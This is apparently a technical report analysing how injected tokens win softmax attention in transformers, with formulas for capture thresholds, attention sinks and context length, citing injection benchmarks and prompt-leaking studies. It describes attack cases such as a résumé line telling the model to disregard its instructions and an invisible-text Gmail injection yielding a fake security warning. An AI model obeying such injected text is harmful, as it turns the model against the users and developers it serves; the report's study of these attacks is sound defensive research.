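# How injected tokens capture softmax attention in transformers, and how context length changes it

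## Softmax attention and prompt injection

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens exchange information through attention. For each position in the text, attention gives every token visible from that position a weight, and the softmax function makes the weights add up to one. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that an application's model will process, and the model carries them out as though they came from its user or developer. The injected tokens' weights are part of the same sum, so any weight they receive leaves less for the user's instruction or some other part of the text.

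### How an attention head divides its weight

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and its attention formula is still the standard one. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head, the unit that carries out attention, multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at the token's own position, the key describes the token for matching with queries, and the value is the content the token passes on. This description is rough because training sets the matrices and nobody assigns them these roles.

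To compute its output at one position, the head takes the query from that position and compares it with the key of every visible token:

eᵢ = (query · keyᵢ) / √d

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The result eᵢ is the logit of token i. In this report, "logit" always means this attention score, though researchers also use the word for the scores from which a model computes its next-word probabilities. Dividing by √d keeps the logits moderate. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large logits would make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from.

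Softmax then turns the logits of all N visible tokens into attention shares:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e_N)]

The exponential makes every share positive, and the division makes the shares add up to one. The head then multiplies each token's value by its share and adds the products to get its output.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the attention shares unchanged, because the common factor cancels, so only differences between logits matter. Dividing token i's share by token j's cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(eᵢ − eⱼ). The ratio between two tokens' shares therefore depends only on their two logits, whatever else is in the context.

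A model contains many attention heads, each with its own matrices and attention weights. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer and six layers, with each layer's output passed to the next. An attention share describes one head and one query, so "the model's attention" to a sentence is an average over heads that may differ greatly.

In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the logits of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero. Only the last token can therefore attend to the whole text, and the model computes the next word from that token's final vector. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every prediction of such a model depends on the last token, which is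 why most of the analysis of capture concerns that token's query. Other queries also matter, because earlier tokens gather information from their predecessors in lower layers, and the last token receives some of it through those tokens' values. An instruction can therefore affect the output even when the last token's query gives the instruction's own tokens very little attention.

### A worked example

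Suppose an attention head assigns three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives attention shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The table gives the shares after a fourth token is added, for three possible values of its logit, with the first three logits unchanged.

| Logit of the fourth token | First token (logit 2) | Second token (logit 1) | Third token (logit 0) | Fourth token |
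|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fourth token | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | – |
| 0 | 61.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 14.7% | 5.4% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 64.4% |

Adding the fourth token lowers the shares of the first three in every row, even when its logit is no higher than the lowest already present, because softmax now divides by a larger total. If the fourth token takes a share a, each earlier share is multiplied by 1 − a. The first token therefore keeps its lead of about 2.7 to 1 over the second, even in the bottom row, where it has less than a quarter of the attention. A moderate lead in logits is enough for a large share. At logit 3, the fourth token is only one unit above the first but takes nearly two thirds of the total.

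The table shows the effect of softmax alone, because the example holds the query and the existing keys fixed. In a trained model, injected text can change these vectors, so the logits may also rise or fall. Text appended at the end doesn't change the keys of earlier tokens, since no token attends to later ones, but its last token supplies a new query. Text inserted near the beginning can change the vectors of every token after it.

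### Attention sinks and position effects

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the context, that draws a large amount of attention while adding little content. The common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so during training the head learns to put the surplus on the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token is chosen because every later position can attend to it and its own vector takes in nothing from the rest of the text.

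*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across the layers and 83% in one of them. Some designs add a separate sink so that the excess attention doesn't have to go to a real token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the version used in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which adds to each head a learnable logit that competes with the real tokens in the softmax. The weights still sum to one, but the real tokens' share is now less than one. The extra logit absorbed much of the weight in some heads, while in others the first token still acted as a sink, and the final MiniMax design omits the logit.

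A position effect occurs when a token's influence depends on where it is in the text. Transformers receive information about token order, and the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones, treats early and late tokens differently. The same sentence can therefore have different attention logits at the start of a document than at the end. A familiar symptom is that a model asked about the first few pages of a long text answers from the last few.

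### What prompt injection is

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives what has become the standard formal definition. An application has a target task, made up of an instruction s and some data x, which it joins into a single prompt and sends to the model. A prompt injection attack modifies x so that the application performs a different task, the injected task, instead. The attacker can write anything into the data but cannot change the instruction or the model. In the paper's running example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has at least three years' experience with a certain programming library, and pastes in the résumé. The applicant has added a line at the end telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and print "yes".

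Once the application joins s and x, the model receives a single sequence of tokens, and the attention formula has no term for who wrote each token. A model can still learn to treat the two parts differently, for example from markers that developers place around the user's message. But in standard attention, any such difference must come through the vectors from which the head computes its queries, keys and values, and softmax still divides the attention weight between the trusted instruction and the other tokens.

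In direct injection, the attacker sends the model a message, typically to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection arrives in outside material that the model processes on someone else's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a software tool's output. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). Liu and colleagues' definition fits indirect injection more closely, since their attacker controls only the data.

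Indirect prompt injection can be simple, as a case from 2025 shows. TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack* describes how the researcher Marco Figueroa demonstrated an attack on Gemini's email summaries in Gmail. He put instructions in the body of an email in white, zero-size letters, which the recipient could not see but Gemini processed. When the recipient asked for a summary, it contained a false warning that the account had been compromised and a phone number to call. In this example, the request for a summary is the trusted instruction, the invisible sentences are the injected tokens, and the rest of the email is filler. The instruction and filler together are the competing tokens.

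### How often injections still succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories as partners. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models working as agents, meaning models that use tools or operate a computer. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, in most scenarios the agent also had to conceal the manipulation in its final answer. This requirement tends to lower the measured rate, because an injection that the agent carried out but openly mentioned did not count.

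The best newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports tests on a later set of 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the chance against Sol was only 3.1%, so these figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. Anthropic was also testing its own model, and it warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, which also showed that vulnerability varies widely between models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon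 and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Two senses of capture

These rates measure what models did, not their attention. Some writers use "capture" to describe the attention itself, but the term has no settled meaning in the literature. It can mean either of two things that are easily confused.

Absolute capture occurs when the injected tokens together receive more than a fraction ρ of one head's attention for one query, where ρ is one half unless otherwise stated. Relative capture occurs when they together receive more attention than the trusted instruction, however small both shares are.

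The four-token example shows the difference between relative and absolute capture. The first token, with logit 2, is the instruction, the second and third are filler, and the fourth is the injection. Relative capture begins when the injection's logit passes 2. Absolute capture begins at about 2.41, where the injection's exponential equals the sum of the other three. In general, that point depends on how many tokens compete and how high their logits are. At a logit of 2.2, the injection has 45% of the attention and the instruction has 37%, so there is relative capture without absolute capture. Absolute capture without relative capture is possible only when ρ is below one half, because a group of tokens with more than half of the attention has more than any other group.

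Sinks make the two senses of capture differ much more. In a head that puts 46.7% of its attention on the first token, an injection could get more than half of the total only if the instruction and all the filler together got less than 3.3%. In a head whose sink gets 83%, absolute capture is impossible, but the injection may still get 5% and the instruction 2%. Since the sink adds little content, that small difference could strongly affect the head's output. It might not change the model's answer, which also depends on the value vectors and all the other heads.

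## The share of attention as a function of logit advantage and number of tokens

In the four-token example, the injection needed a logit of about 2.41 to take half of the attention. With thousands of competing tokens, it needs a higher logit, which can be calculated from the softmax formula. The calculation is simplest when all the competing tokens have the same logit.

### The share formula

Suppose a head's query sees n competing tokens, each with logit c, and k injected tokens, each with logit c + Δ. The difference Δ is the logit advantage. The competing tokens add n·exp(c) to the softmax total and the injected tokens add k·exp(c + Δ), so the injected tokens together receive

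share = k·exp(c + Δ) / [k·exp(c + Δ) + n·exp(c)] = k·exp(Δ) / [k·exp(Δ) + n]

The injected tokens' share of attention follows from the softmax formula alone and depends only on their logit advantage (Δ), the number of injected tokens (k) and the number of competing tokens (n). With no advantage (Δ = 0), the share is k/(k + n), the injected tokens' fraction of all tokens. Each injected token weighs as much as exp(Δ) competing tokens, which is about 3 at Δ = 1, 20 at Δ = 3 and 2,981 at Δ = 8. A single injected token with an advantage of 8 therefore gets about 75% of the attention against 1,000 competing tokens, but only 27% against 8,000.

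*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes the same effect in attacks that try to extract an application's hidden instructions, where a mild logit advantage of the attacker's tokens over the defensive instruction becomes a much larger gap in attention weight.

### Log-odds and the capture threshold

The formula becomes easier to use as odds, meaning the injected tokens' share divided by everyone else's. The odds are k·exp(Δ)/n, and their logarithm is

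log-odds = Δ + log k − log n

The advantage, the length of the injection and the length of the rest of the context now contribute separate terms that add up. Absolute capture at level ρ begins when the log-odds reach log(ρ/(1−ρ)), which gives the capture threshold

Δ* = log(n/k) + log(ρ/(1−ρ))

For ρ = ½ the second term is zero, so the threshold is log(n/k). It is 2.2 logits higher for 90% of the attention and 2.2 lower for 10%. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition to define successful retrieval from a long text. There, the condition applies to one relevant token that the model ought to find, rather than to an injection.

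| Competing tokens (n) | Share at Δ = 8, k = 1 | Share at Δ = 8, k = 20 | Δ for a 10% share, k = 1 | Δ for a 50% share, k = 1 | Δ for a 90% share, k = 1 | Δ for a 50% share, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 98.4% | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| 8,000 | 27.1% | 88.2% | 6.8 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| 128,000 | 2.3% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 5.6% | 11.6 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 10.8 |

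As the context in this table grows a thousandfold, a single token's share at a fixed advantage of 8 falls from three quarters to almost nothing, but the threshold only doubles. Each doubling of n raises the threshold by just log 2, or 0.69 logits. An injection whose advantage grew by that much at every doubling would keep its share of attention. The formula takes Δ as given, so it doesn't show whether trained heads can produce such an increase.

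Injecting more tokens has the opposite effect to lengthening the rest of the context, and the two numbers matter only through their ratio, n/k. Twenty injected tokens lower every threshold by log 20, or 3.0 logits, which is the same as making the rest of the context twenty times shorter. Two hundred lower it by 5.3 logits. An injection that grows in proportion to the rest of the context keeps its share of attention at the same logit advantage.

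An experiment on guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, comes close to varying k alone. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed an unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text and measured the attention the passage received from the last token before the model's verdict, averaged over heads and layers. In a control, copies of the passage filled the whole text, so k grew with length while the number of other tokens, such as the system prompt and formatting markers, stayed about the same. The log-odds should therefore rise with log k. In all six models examined, the copies together received more attention at 32,000 words than at 250. With neutral filler, the passage's share fell in all six.

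### A gradual change that can look like a step

The share changes smoothly around the threshold Δ*, because it is a logistic function of Δ, an S-shaped curve. The curve's slope is share × (1 − share), which is greatest at a share of one half, where it is only a quarter. One extra logit there raises the share from 50% to 73%. Far below the threshold, where the share is approximately k·exp(Δ)/n, one extra logit multiplies it by 2.7.

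Raising the share from 10% to 90% takes an increase of 2·log 9, or about 4.4, in logit advantage, whatever n and k are. A longer context shifts the curve of share against logit advantage to the right without changing its steepness. At a fixed advantage, the share falls from 90% to 10% when the number of competing tokens grows by a factor of 81. For example, a single token with an advantage of 8 gets 90% of the attention against about 330 competing tokens and 10% against about 27,000.

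The curve does look like a step if Δ is measured in units of log n. Write Δ = s·log n, with k = 1. The share becomes

share = 1 / [1 + n^(1−s)]

As n grows without limit, the share tends to 0 for every s below 1 and to 1 for every s above 1. This happens because the share rises from 10% to 90% over a fixed 4.4 logits, which become a smaller and smaller part of log n. Real contexts are a long way from that limit. At s = 0.8, the share is 20% with 1,000 competing tokens and 6% with a million. At s = 1.2, it is 80% and 94%. The rise from 10% to 90% spans 0.64 units of s at 1,000 tokens and still spans 0.32 at a million. Shrinking it to 0.1 would take about 10¹⁹ tokens. A sharp critical point is therefore a poor description of a model with a million-token window, although it is accurate in the limit.

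### Competing tokens with different logits

In practice, the competing tokens have different logits. A head may give punctuation a very low logit, most words a middling one and a few words a logit close to the injection's. The formula still holds if the common logit c is replaced by a single number calculated from their logits.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Masks*, give a derivation for diffusion transformers, which are models that generate images, speech or video by removing noise in repeated steps. Their models put the instruction, the unfinished output and any reference images into one sequence, and the derivation concerns one relevant reference token among N competing ones. Let its logit be a and the others' logits b₁ to b_N. Its share is at least ρ when

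a − log[exp(b₁) + … + exp(b_N)] ≥ log(ρ/(1−ρ))

The next step is to define the effective competing logit, the logarithm of the average exponentiated logit:

b_eff = log{[exp(b₁) + … + exp(b_N)] / N}

The logarithm of the sum is then log N + b_eff, and the condition becomes

a − b_eff ≥ log N + log(ρ/(1−ρ))

This is the earlier threshold for k = 1, with Δ now measured from b_eff. One reference image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels adds about 4,000 tokens, so a single relevant token would need a lead of about 8.3 logits to get half the attention among them. Eight such images would raise that to about 10.4 if b_eff stayed the same. Liu, Li and colleagues use the derivation to motivate a new attention layout and don't measure the logits, so their experiments don't provide evidence about language models. The algebra applies to language models too because it uses only softmax.

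The effective competing logit, b_eff, is at least the average of the competing logits and can be much higher, because exponentiating gives the highest logits the most influence. For example, if 999 tokens have logit 0 and one has logit 7, the average logit is 0.007 but b_eff is 0.74, since the single high token contributes slightly more to the sum of exponentials than all the others combined. Comparing the injection with a typical word in the document can therefore overstate its advantage. If the competing logits are random, b_eff also depends on their spread.

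The derivation assumed that all k injected tokens have advantage Δ, but an injected sentence also contains articles, commas and other tokens that may have no advantage in a given head. As with the ordinary tokens, let a_eff be the logarithm of the injected tokens' average exponentiated logit. The log-odds are then (a_eff − b_eff) + log k − log n. One token with an advantage of 8 weighs as much as 2,981 ordinary tokens. Adding nineteen tokens with no advantage raises the total to only 3,000, while adding nineteen with an advantage of 8 raises it to 59,619. Lengthening an injection helps the attacker by log k only if the added tokens draw as much attention as the existing ones.

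Bansal and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the target's share that don't require knowing every logit. If all n competing tokens have logits at least Δ below the target's, its share is at least 1/[1 + n·exp(−Δ)], which is the equal-logit formula for one token. If at least m competing tokens have logits no more than Δ below the target's, its share is at most 1/[1 + m·exp(−Δ)], whatever the other logits are. For example, if 1% of 128,000 competing tokens have logits within 5 of an injected token's, those 1,280 tokens alone limit its share to about 10%. If a constant fraction of the text always stays within a fixed distance of the target's logit, the target's share goes to zero as the text grows, which is the simplest form of attention dispersion.

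Added text may well contain such close competitors. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested open-weight models on questions whose answer depended on one supporting fact. They kept the fact and increased the background text around it from nothing to about 4,000 tokens. The fact's share of attention fell, as it would if the added tokens all had the same logit, below the fact's. But the fact's tokens also dropped in the ranking of all tokens by attention weight, which would not happen in that case. Either some of the added text had higher logits than the fact, or the fact's own logits fell when the surrounding text changed. In both cases the fact's advantage shrank, so log n alone understates the effect of the extra text.

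### Comparing the formula with measured shares

Measurements by Bansal and colleagues can be used to check how well a fixed advantage describes an actual language model. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, texts of increasing length that each contained one relevant item. In one task the model had to find a single faulty transaction in a bank log, and in the other a one-line bug in a code repository. They recorded the share of attention that the relevant tokens received while the model wrote its answer, averaged over all layers and heads.

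The last column below is calculated from the measured share at 512 tokens, assuming that k and the advantage stay fixed and n grows in proportion to the context. The number of relevant tokens then cancels out. Bansal and colleagues did not make this calculation.

| Task | Context length (tokens) | Measured share | Share if the advantage stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 46% | starting point |
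| Bank log | 2,536 | 22% | 15% |
| Bank log | 5,120 | 11% | 8% |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 4% | 4% |
| Code bug | 512 | 64% | starting point |
| Code bug | 2,050 | 38% | 31% |
| Code bug | 7,450 | 26% | 11% |
| Code bug | 10,000 | 12% | 8% |

The agreement is fairly good for a formula with no free parameters, but part of it is probably luck. The model produced a fixed budget of several thousand "thinking" tokens before each answer. These also compete for attention, but the stated context lengths don't include them. With 4,000 thinking tokens, the number of competitors in the bank task would grow only threefold between the shortest and the longest text, instead of nineteenfold, and a fixed advantage would leave the relevant tokens with about 22% of the attention.

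Averaging over heads has a similar effect. Two heads that give the relevant tokens 90% and 2% of their attention average 46%, the same as the measured starting point. If the number of competing tokens then increased nineteenfold, the average would still be about 16%, because the first head would still give the relevant tokens about 32%. Both corrections raise the share that a fixed advantage would give, but the measured share at 9,560 tokens was 4%, so the advantage itself probably fell as the text grew.

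Another measurement shows directly that the logit advantage isn't constant. Bansal and colleagues switched off the model's positional encoding, which builds word order into queries and keys, without changing the text or the weights. In the bank task, this lowered the relevant tokens' share of attention from 46% to 44% at 512 tokens, from 11% to 3% at 5,120, and from 4% to 1% at 9,560. The number of tokens was the same with and without the encoding, so the loss must come from the logits. If we treat the averages as a single head, the advantage fell by about 1.4 logits at each of the two longer lengths.

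### An attention sink among the competing tokens

A sink is the extreme case of unequal competitors. If n ordinary tokens have logit 0 and the first token is a sink with logit 12, the sink weighs as much as exp(12), or about 163,000, ordinary tokens. One injected token then needs a logit of log(n + 163,000) to take half of the attention.

| Ordinary tokens | Δ* without a sink | Δ* with a sink at 12 | Sink's share before the injection |
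|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 12.01 | 99.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.99 | 12.05 | 95.3% |
| 128,000 | 11.76 | 12.58 | 56.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 13.97 | 14.0% |

Here Δ* is still the lead over an ordinary token. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the threshold rises by 2.77 logits without the sink and by 0.53 with it. The injection mainly has to outweigh the sink, and document length hardly matters until the ordinary tokens together weigh about as much as the sink. The effective competing logit b_eff falls from 3.06 to 0.82 over this range because the added ordinary tokens dilute the sink in the average, and this fall offsets most of the rise in log n.

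The sink also reduces the attention share of an injection below the threshold and makes that share much less sensitive to context length. With a logit advantage of 8 over ordinary tokens, one injected token gets 1.7% of the attention at 8,000 tokens and 1.0% at 128,000. Without the sink, it would get 27% and 2.3%.

Twelve logits is an assumption, and a strong one for short contexts, so we can redo the calculation from measured shares. If a sink holds a share f of the attention before the injection, doubling the ordinary tokens raises the threshold by log(2 − f), provided the sink's lead over them stays the same. For the 46.7% average that Qiu and colleagues measured, this gives 0.43 logits per doubling, compared with 0.69 without a sink. For the layer with 83%, it gives 0.16. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* says Qiu and colleagues also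 reported that a learned gate on each head's output reduced the first token's average share to 4.8%. With a sink that small, each doubling raises the threshold by 0.67 logits, nearly as much as without a sink.

It is less clear whether a sink's lead stays the same as the context grows. The same 2026 paper measured sinks at several lengths, though only in models with about one million parameters, trained on artificial sequences of 96 symbols. In ordinary softmax models, the first token's average share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768. The paper calls this fall "mostly arithmetic", since the same preference for the first token gives it a smaller share when attention is split among more tokens. It adds that the share rose relative to an even split, from about 30 times to about 97 times, and concludes that the sink was getting worse.

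That conclusion calls for caution because the ratio of the sink's share to an even split rises with length even when the sink's lead is constant. If a single head had a constant lead that produced the 31.6% share at 96 tokens, the sink's share at 768 tokens would be about 8%, or 60 times an even split. The measured sink was stronger than that, so its lead may have grown, but averaging over different heads could produce the same pattern. The first token's share at 96 tokens also varied widely, at 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5% in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The results support the arithmetic but provide little evidence about how strong sinks become in a large model with a long context.

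When Chen and colleagues lengthened the neutral text from 250 to 32,000 words, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. In a single head with equal competitors, a passage that started with a small share and kept a fixed advantage would lose share nearly in proportion to length. Sinks may help explain the smaller drop. The tokens outside the passage and the filler, which include the start marker and the system prompt, lost only a little attention in most of the models. If those tokens already held much of the softmax total, extra filler would have increased that total slowly. The drop would also be smaller if the passage was far above the threshold in a few heads, and the averages don't separate the two explanations.

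For individual heads, Chen and colleagues exclude the sink by dividing the passage's attention per token by the filler's attention per token. The softmax total cancels, so the ratio equals exp(a_eff − b_eff), with b_eff computed over the filler alone. Anyone with access to the model can record the attention weights and calculate the logit advantage from them. In the heads with the highest ratios, the ratio stayed well above 1 at every length. At 32,000 words, those heads gave the passage between 3% and 15% of their attention on average, depending on the model. For a passage of 100 words, that corresponds to an advantage of roughly 2.4 to 4.0 logits when b_eff is computed over all the other tokens, including sinks. The passage would need an advantage of 5.8 logits to receive half of the attention.

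## The injection's share compared with the instruction's share

The thresholds calculated so far are for absolute capture, which gets harder as the context grows because every added token increases the softmax total. Relative capture doesn't depend on that total. A long document can draw most of a head's attention away from an injection and still leave the injection with three times as much attention as the user's instruction.

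### Why filler cancels

Suppose the trusted instruction has m tokens, each with a logit Δ_ins above that of an ordinary filler token, and the k injected tokens have an advantage of Δ_inj over the same filler token. As with two single tokens, the softmax total cancels when one group's share is divided by the other's:

injection's share / instruction's share = k·exp(Δ_inj) / [m·exp(Δ_ins)] = (k/m)·exp(Δ_inj − Δ_ins)

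This derivation uses only the softmax formula. Neither the amount of filler nor its logits appear in the result, because Δ_inj − Δ_ins is the difference between the injection's logit and the instruction's. Filler that draws almost as much attention as the instruction lowers both shares a great deal without changing their ratio. An attention sink also cancels out of the ratio. If the tokens within a group have different logits, the formula still holds with each group's effective logit in place of the common one.

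Relative capture begins when the ratio passes 1, which happens at

Δ_inj = Δ_ins + log(m/k)

To receive more attention than the instruction, an injection of the same length needs only a slightly higher logit. An injection a tenth as long needs a logit about 2.3 higher than the instruction's, regardless of the document's length.

### An instruction of 50 tokens against an injection of 20

A 50-token instruction with an advantage of 6 over filler weighs as much as about 20,171 filler tokens (50·exp(6)), and a 20-token injection with an advantage of 8 weighs as much as about 59,619 (20·exp(8)). The last column of the table gives the advantage at which this injection would receive half of the attention.

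| Filler tokens | Instruction's share | Injection's share | Filler's share | Injection ÷ instruction | Δ_inj for absolute capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 73.8% | 1.2% | 2.96 | 6.96 |
| 10,000 | 22.5% | 66.4% | 11.1% | 2.96 | 7.32 |
| 100,000 | 11.2% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 2.96 | 8.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 92.6% | 2.96 | 10.84 |

The injection loses absolute capture at about 39,400 filler tokens, where the combined attention weight of the instruction and the filler equals its own. It keeps relative capture in every row because the threshold for relative capture stays at 6.92. The two thresholds are almost equal when there is little filler, since nearly all the other weight is then on the instruction, but they are almost four logits apart at a million tokens.

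The shares depend only on each group's total weight. The instruction would have the same shares if five of its tokens had an advantage of 8.3 and the other forty-five had none, which is probably closer to how a real head weights a sentence with a few important words.

The ratio of the two shares stays constant for one head and one query as filler is added, but published measurements usually average over many heads, and the ratio of averaged shares can change. For example, in one head the instruction might weigh as much as 40,000 filler tokens and the injection as much as 10,000, while in another the instruction weighs 1,000 and the injection 9,000. With 1,000 filler tokens, the average shares are 44% for the instruction and 51% for the injection. With 100,000, they are 14% and 7%. The instruction now has the larger average share, although no logit has changed and each head's ratio is the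 same. This happens because the instruction and injection together weigh less in the second head, which favours the injection, so filler dilutes that head sooner. A ratio of averaged shares that changes with length is therefore weak evidence that the logits have changed.

### How a fixed prefix loses attention

Both shares in the table fall as filler accumulates. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this fall for a single fixed prefix in controllable generation, where a developer steers a model by placing a short prefix before the prompt. The prefix can be ordinary words, such as "Very positive:", or a set of trained vectors. As the model writes, its own output becomes the filler. The paper defines attention dilution as the steady decrease in the total attention a fixed prefix receives as the sequence gets longer.

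Their first result assumes that the logits at all positions have the same distribution. The expected attention on the prefix is then

expected share = prefix length / total length

so a prefix of 20 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a sequence of 200 and 2% in a sequence of 1,000. Their proof needs every position to receive the same expected weight. Equal average logits, which they offer as a gloss on the assumption, wouldn't guarantee this, because a position whose logit varies more has a larger average exponential.

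They also prove a result under a much weaker condition. If the prefix's average exponentiated logit is never more than C times that of the other tokens, the prefix's share is at most

C·(prefix length) / [C·(prefix length) + (number of other tokens)]

Under this condition, the prefix's logit advantage is at most log C. Once the other tokens outweigh the prefix, its share falls at least as fast as one over the total length.

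To test the prediction, Yang and colleagues recorded the prefix's attention at each generation step, using three prefix-based methods on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). For each method, they fitted the curve C/(t + D), where t is the step number and C and D are constants (this C is not the bound above). The curves followed the data closely, with a high average R², and Yang and colleagues take this as support for the prefix's attention decaying as one over length.

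The fits support a constant advantage more directly than they support equal logits. If the prefix has length p and a constant advantage Δ over the prompt and the generated text, its share after t generated tokens is p·exp(Δ) / [p·exp(Δ) + prompt length + t]. This has the form C/(t + D), with C = p·exp(Δ), so any constant Δ would produce a good fit, and the fitted C would show how large Δ is. The evidence is limited because two free constants can fit many smoothly falling curves, and because the outputs were at most 512 tokens long, far shorter than the contexts in which most indirect injections arrive.

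The steering also weakened. With one of the methods, Air-Decoding, a classifier judged 92% of the first halves of 512-token outputs to have the requested sentiment, but only 75% of the second halves. For 256-token outputs, the figures were 94% and 92%. Text might drift for other reasons as it gets longer, but adding a length-dependent bonus to the prefix's logits recovered part of the loss.

A developer's instruction at the top of a prompt is much like such a prefix, so it should also lose attention as a document or conversation grows. An injection of fixed length is diluted in the same way. If the logits of both groups stay the same, the injection gains no attention relative to the instruction, and the attention they both lose goes to the filler.

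### When filler changes the ratio

The cancellation holds only if adding filler doesn't change the difference between the injection's logit and the instruction's. Filler can change that difference by moving the two groups of tokens to different distances from the query or by altering the vectors the head uses to compute the logits.

In many models, the positional encoding makes a logit depend on the distance between the query and the key. An email assistant typically receives the instruction, then an email containing the injection, and then begins its answer. Extra text between the instruction and the injection moves only the instruction further from the answer. In a head that gives nearby tokens higher logits, this lowers the instruction's logit and shifts the ratio in the injection's favour. Extra text after the injection moves both further from the answer by the same number of tokens,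 but their logits may change by different amounts.

Filler can also change the keys of the tokens after it, so text inserted between the instruction and the injection can change the injection's keys but not the instruction's. It also changes the query, because the last token's vector already contains information from the filler, added in lower layers. In the first layer, only the change in position matters, because each token's vector doesn't yet contain anything from other tokens.

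If the difference between the two logits changes by x, the ratio changes by a factor of exp(x), so moderate changes matter. For scale, the relevant tokens in the bank log lost 1.4 logits of advantage when Bansal and colleagues switched off the positional encoding. If the injection in the worked example lost that much and the instruction lost nothing, the ratio would fall from 2.96 to 0.73 and relative capture would end. If only the instruction lost it, the ratio would rise to 12. Context length could then create or remove relative capture, and softmax alone doesn't determine which.

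Yang and colleagues ran a check that bears on this indirectly. They increased the prefix's logits in every layer and measured what fraction of the attention left for all the other tokens went to the nearest two, four, six or eight. The increase left these fractions almost unchanged on both GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B. Softmax guarantees this within one layer if the other tokens' logits don't change, but not across layers, because a stronger prefix changes the vectors that later layers receive. The result suggests that a large shift of attention towards one group can leave the ratios among the remaining tokens roughly intact. But the check compared nearby and distant text at the same length, so it doesn't show how thousands of extra tokens would affect the shares of attention that an instruction and an injection receive.

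Anyone who can record a model's attention weights can test the assumption by plotting the logarithm of the ratio against context length for each head. A flat line means the filler cancels, and a slope shows how fast one group's share is growing relative to the other's.

### How a small logit advantage could become a large gap in attention

If filler cancels, relative capture depends on how the injection's logits compare with the instruction's. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* measures both, which is unusual. It examines attacks in which a user tries to extract an application's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Developers often add a sentence forbidding the model to reveal them. More than 80% of the 1,200 applications tested leaked their prompts, and about 52% of those that leaked contained such a sentence.

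To see why the defensive instruction failed, the paper compares its tokens with those of the attacker's query. The main measure is the defensive instruction's average attention divided by the sum of the two groups' averages. The softmax total cancels out of this fraction, so it measures relative rather than absolute capture. The experiments combined 10 system prompts, 200 adversarial queries and 100 defensive instructions, giving 200,000 cases for each of three open-weight models. The fraction tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, starting from the first token of the answer. The paper calls this shift towards the query "attention drift".

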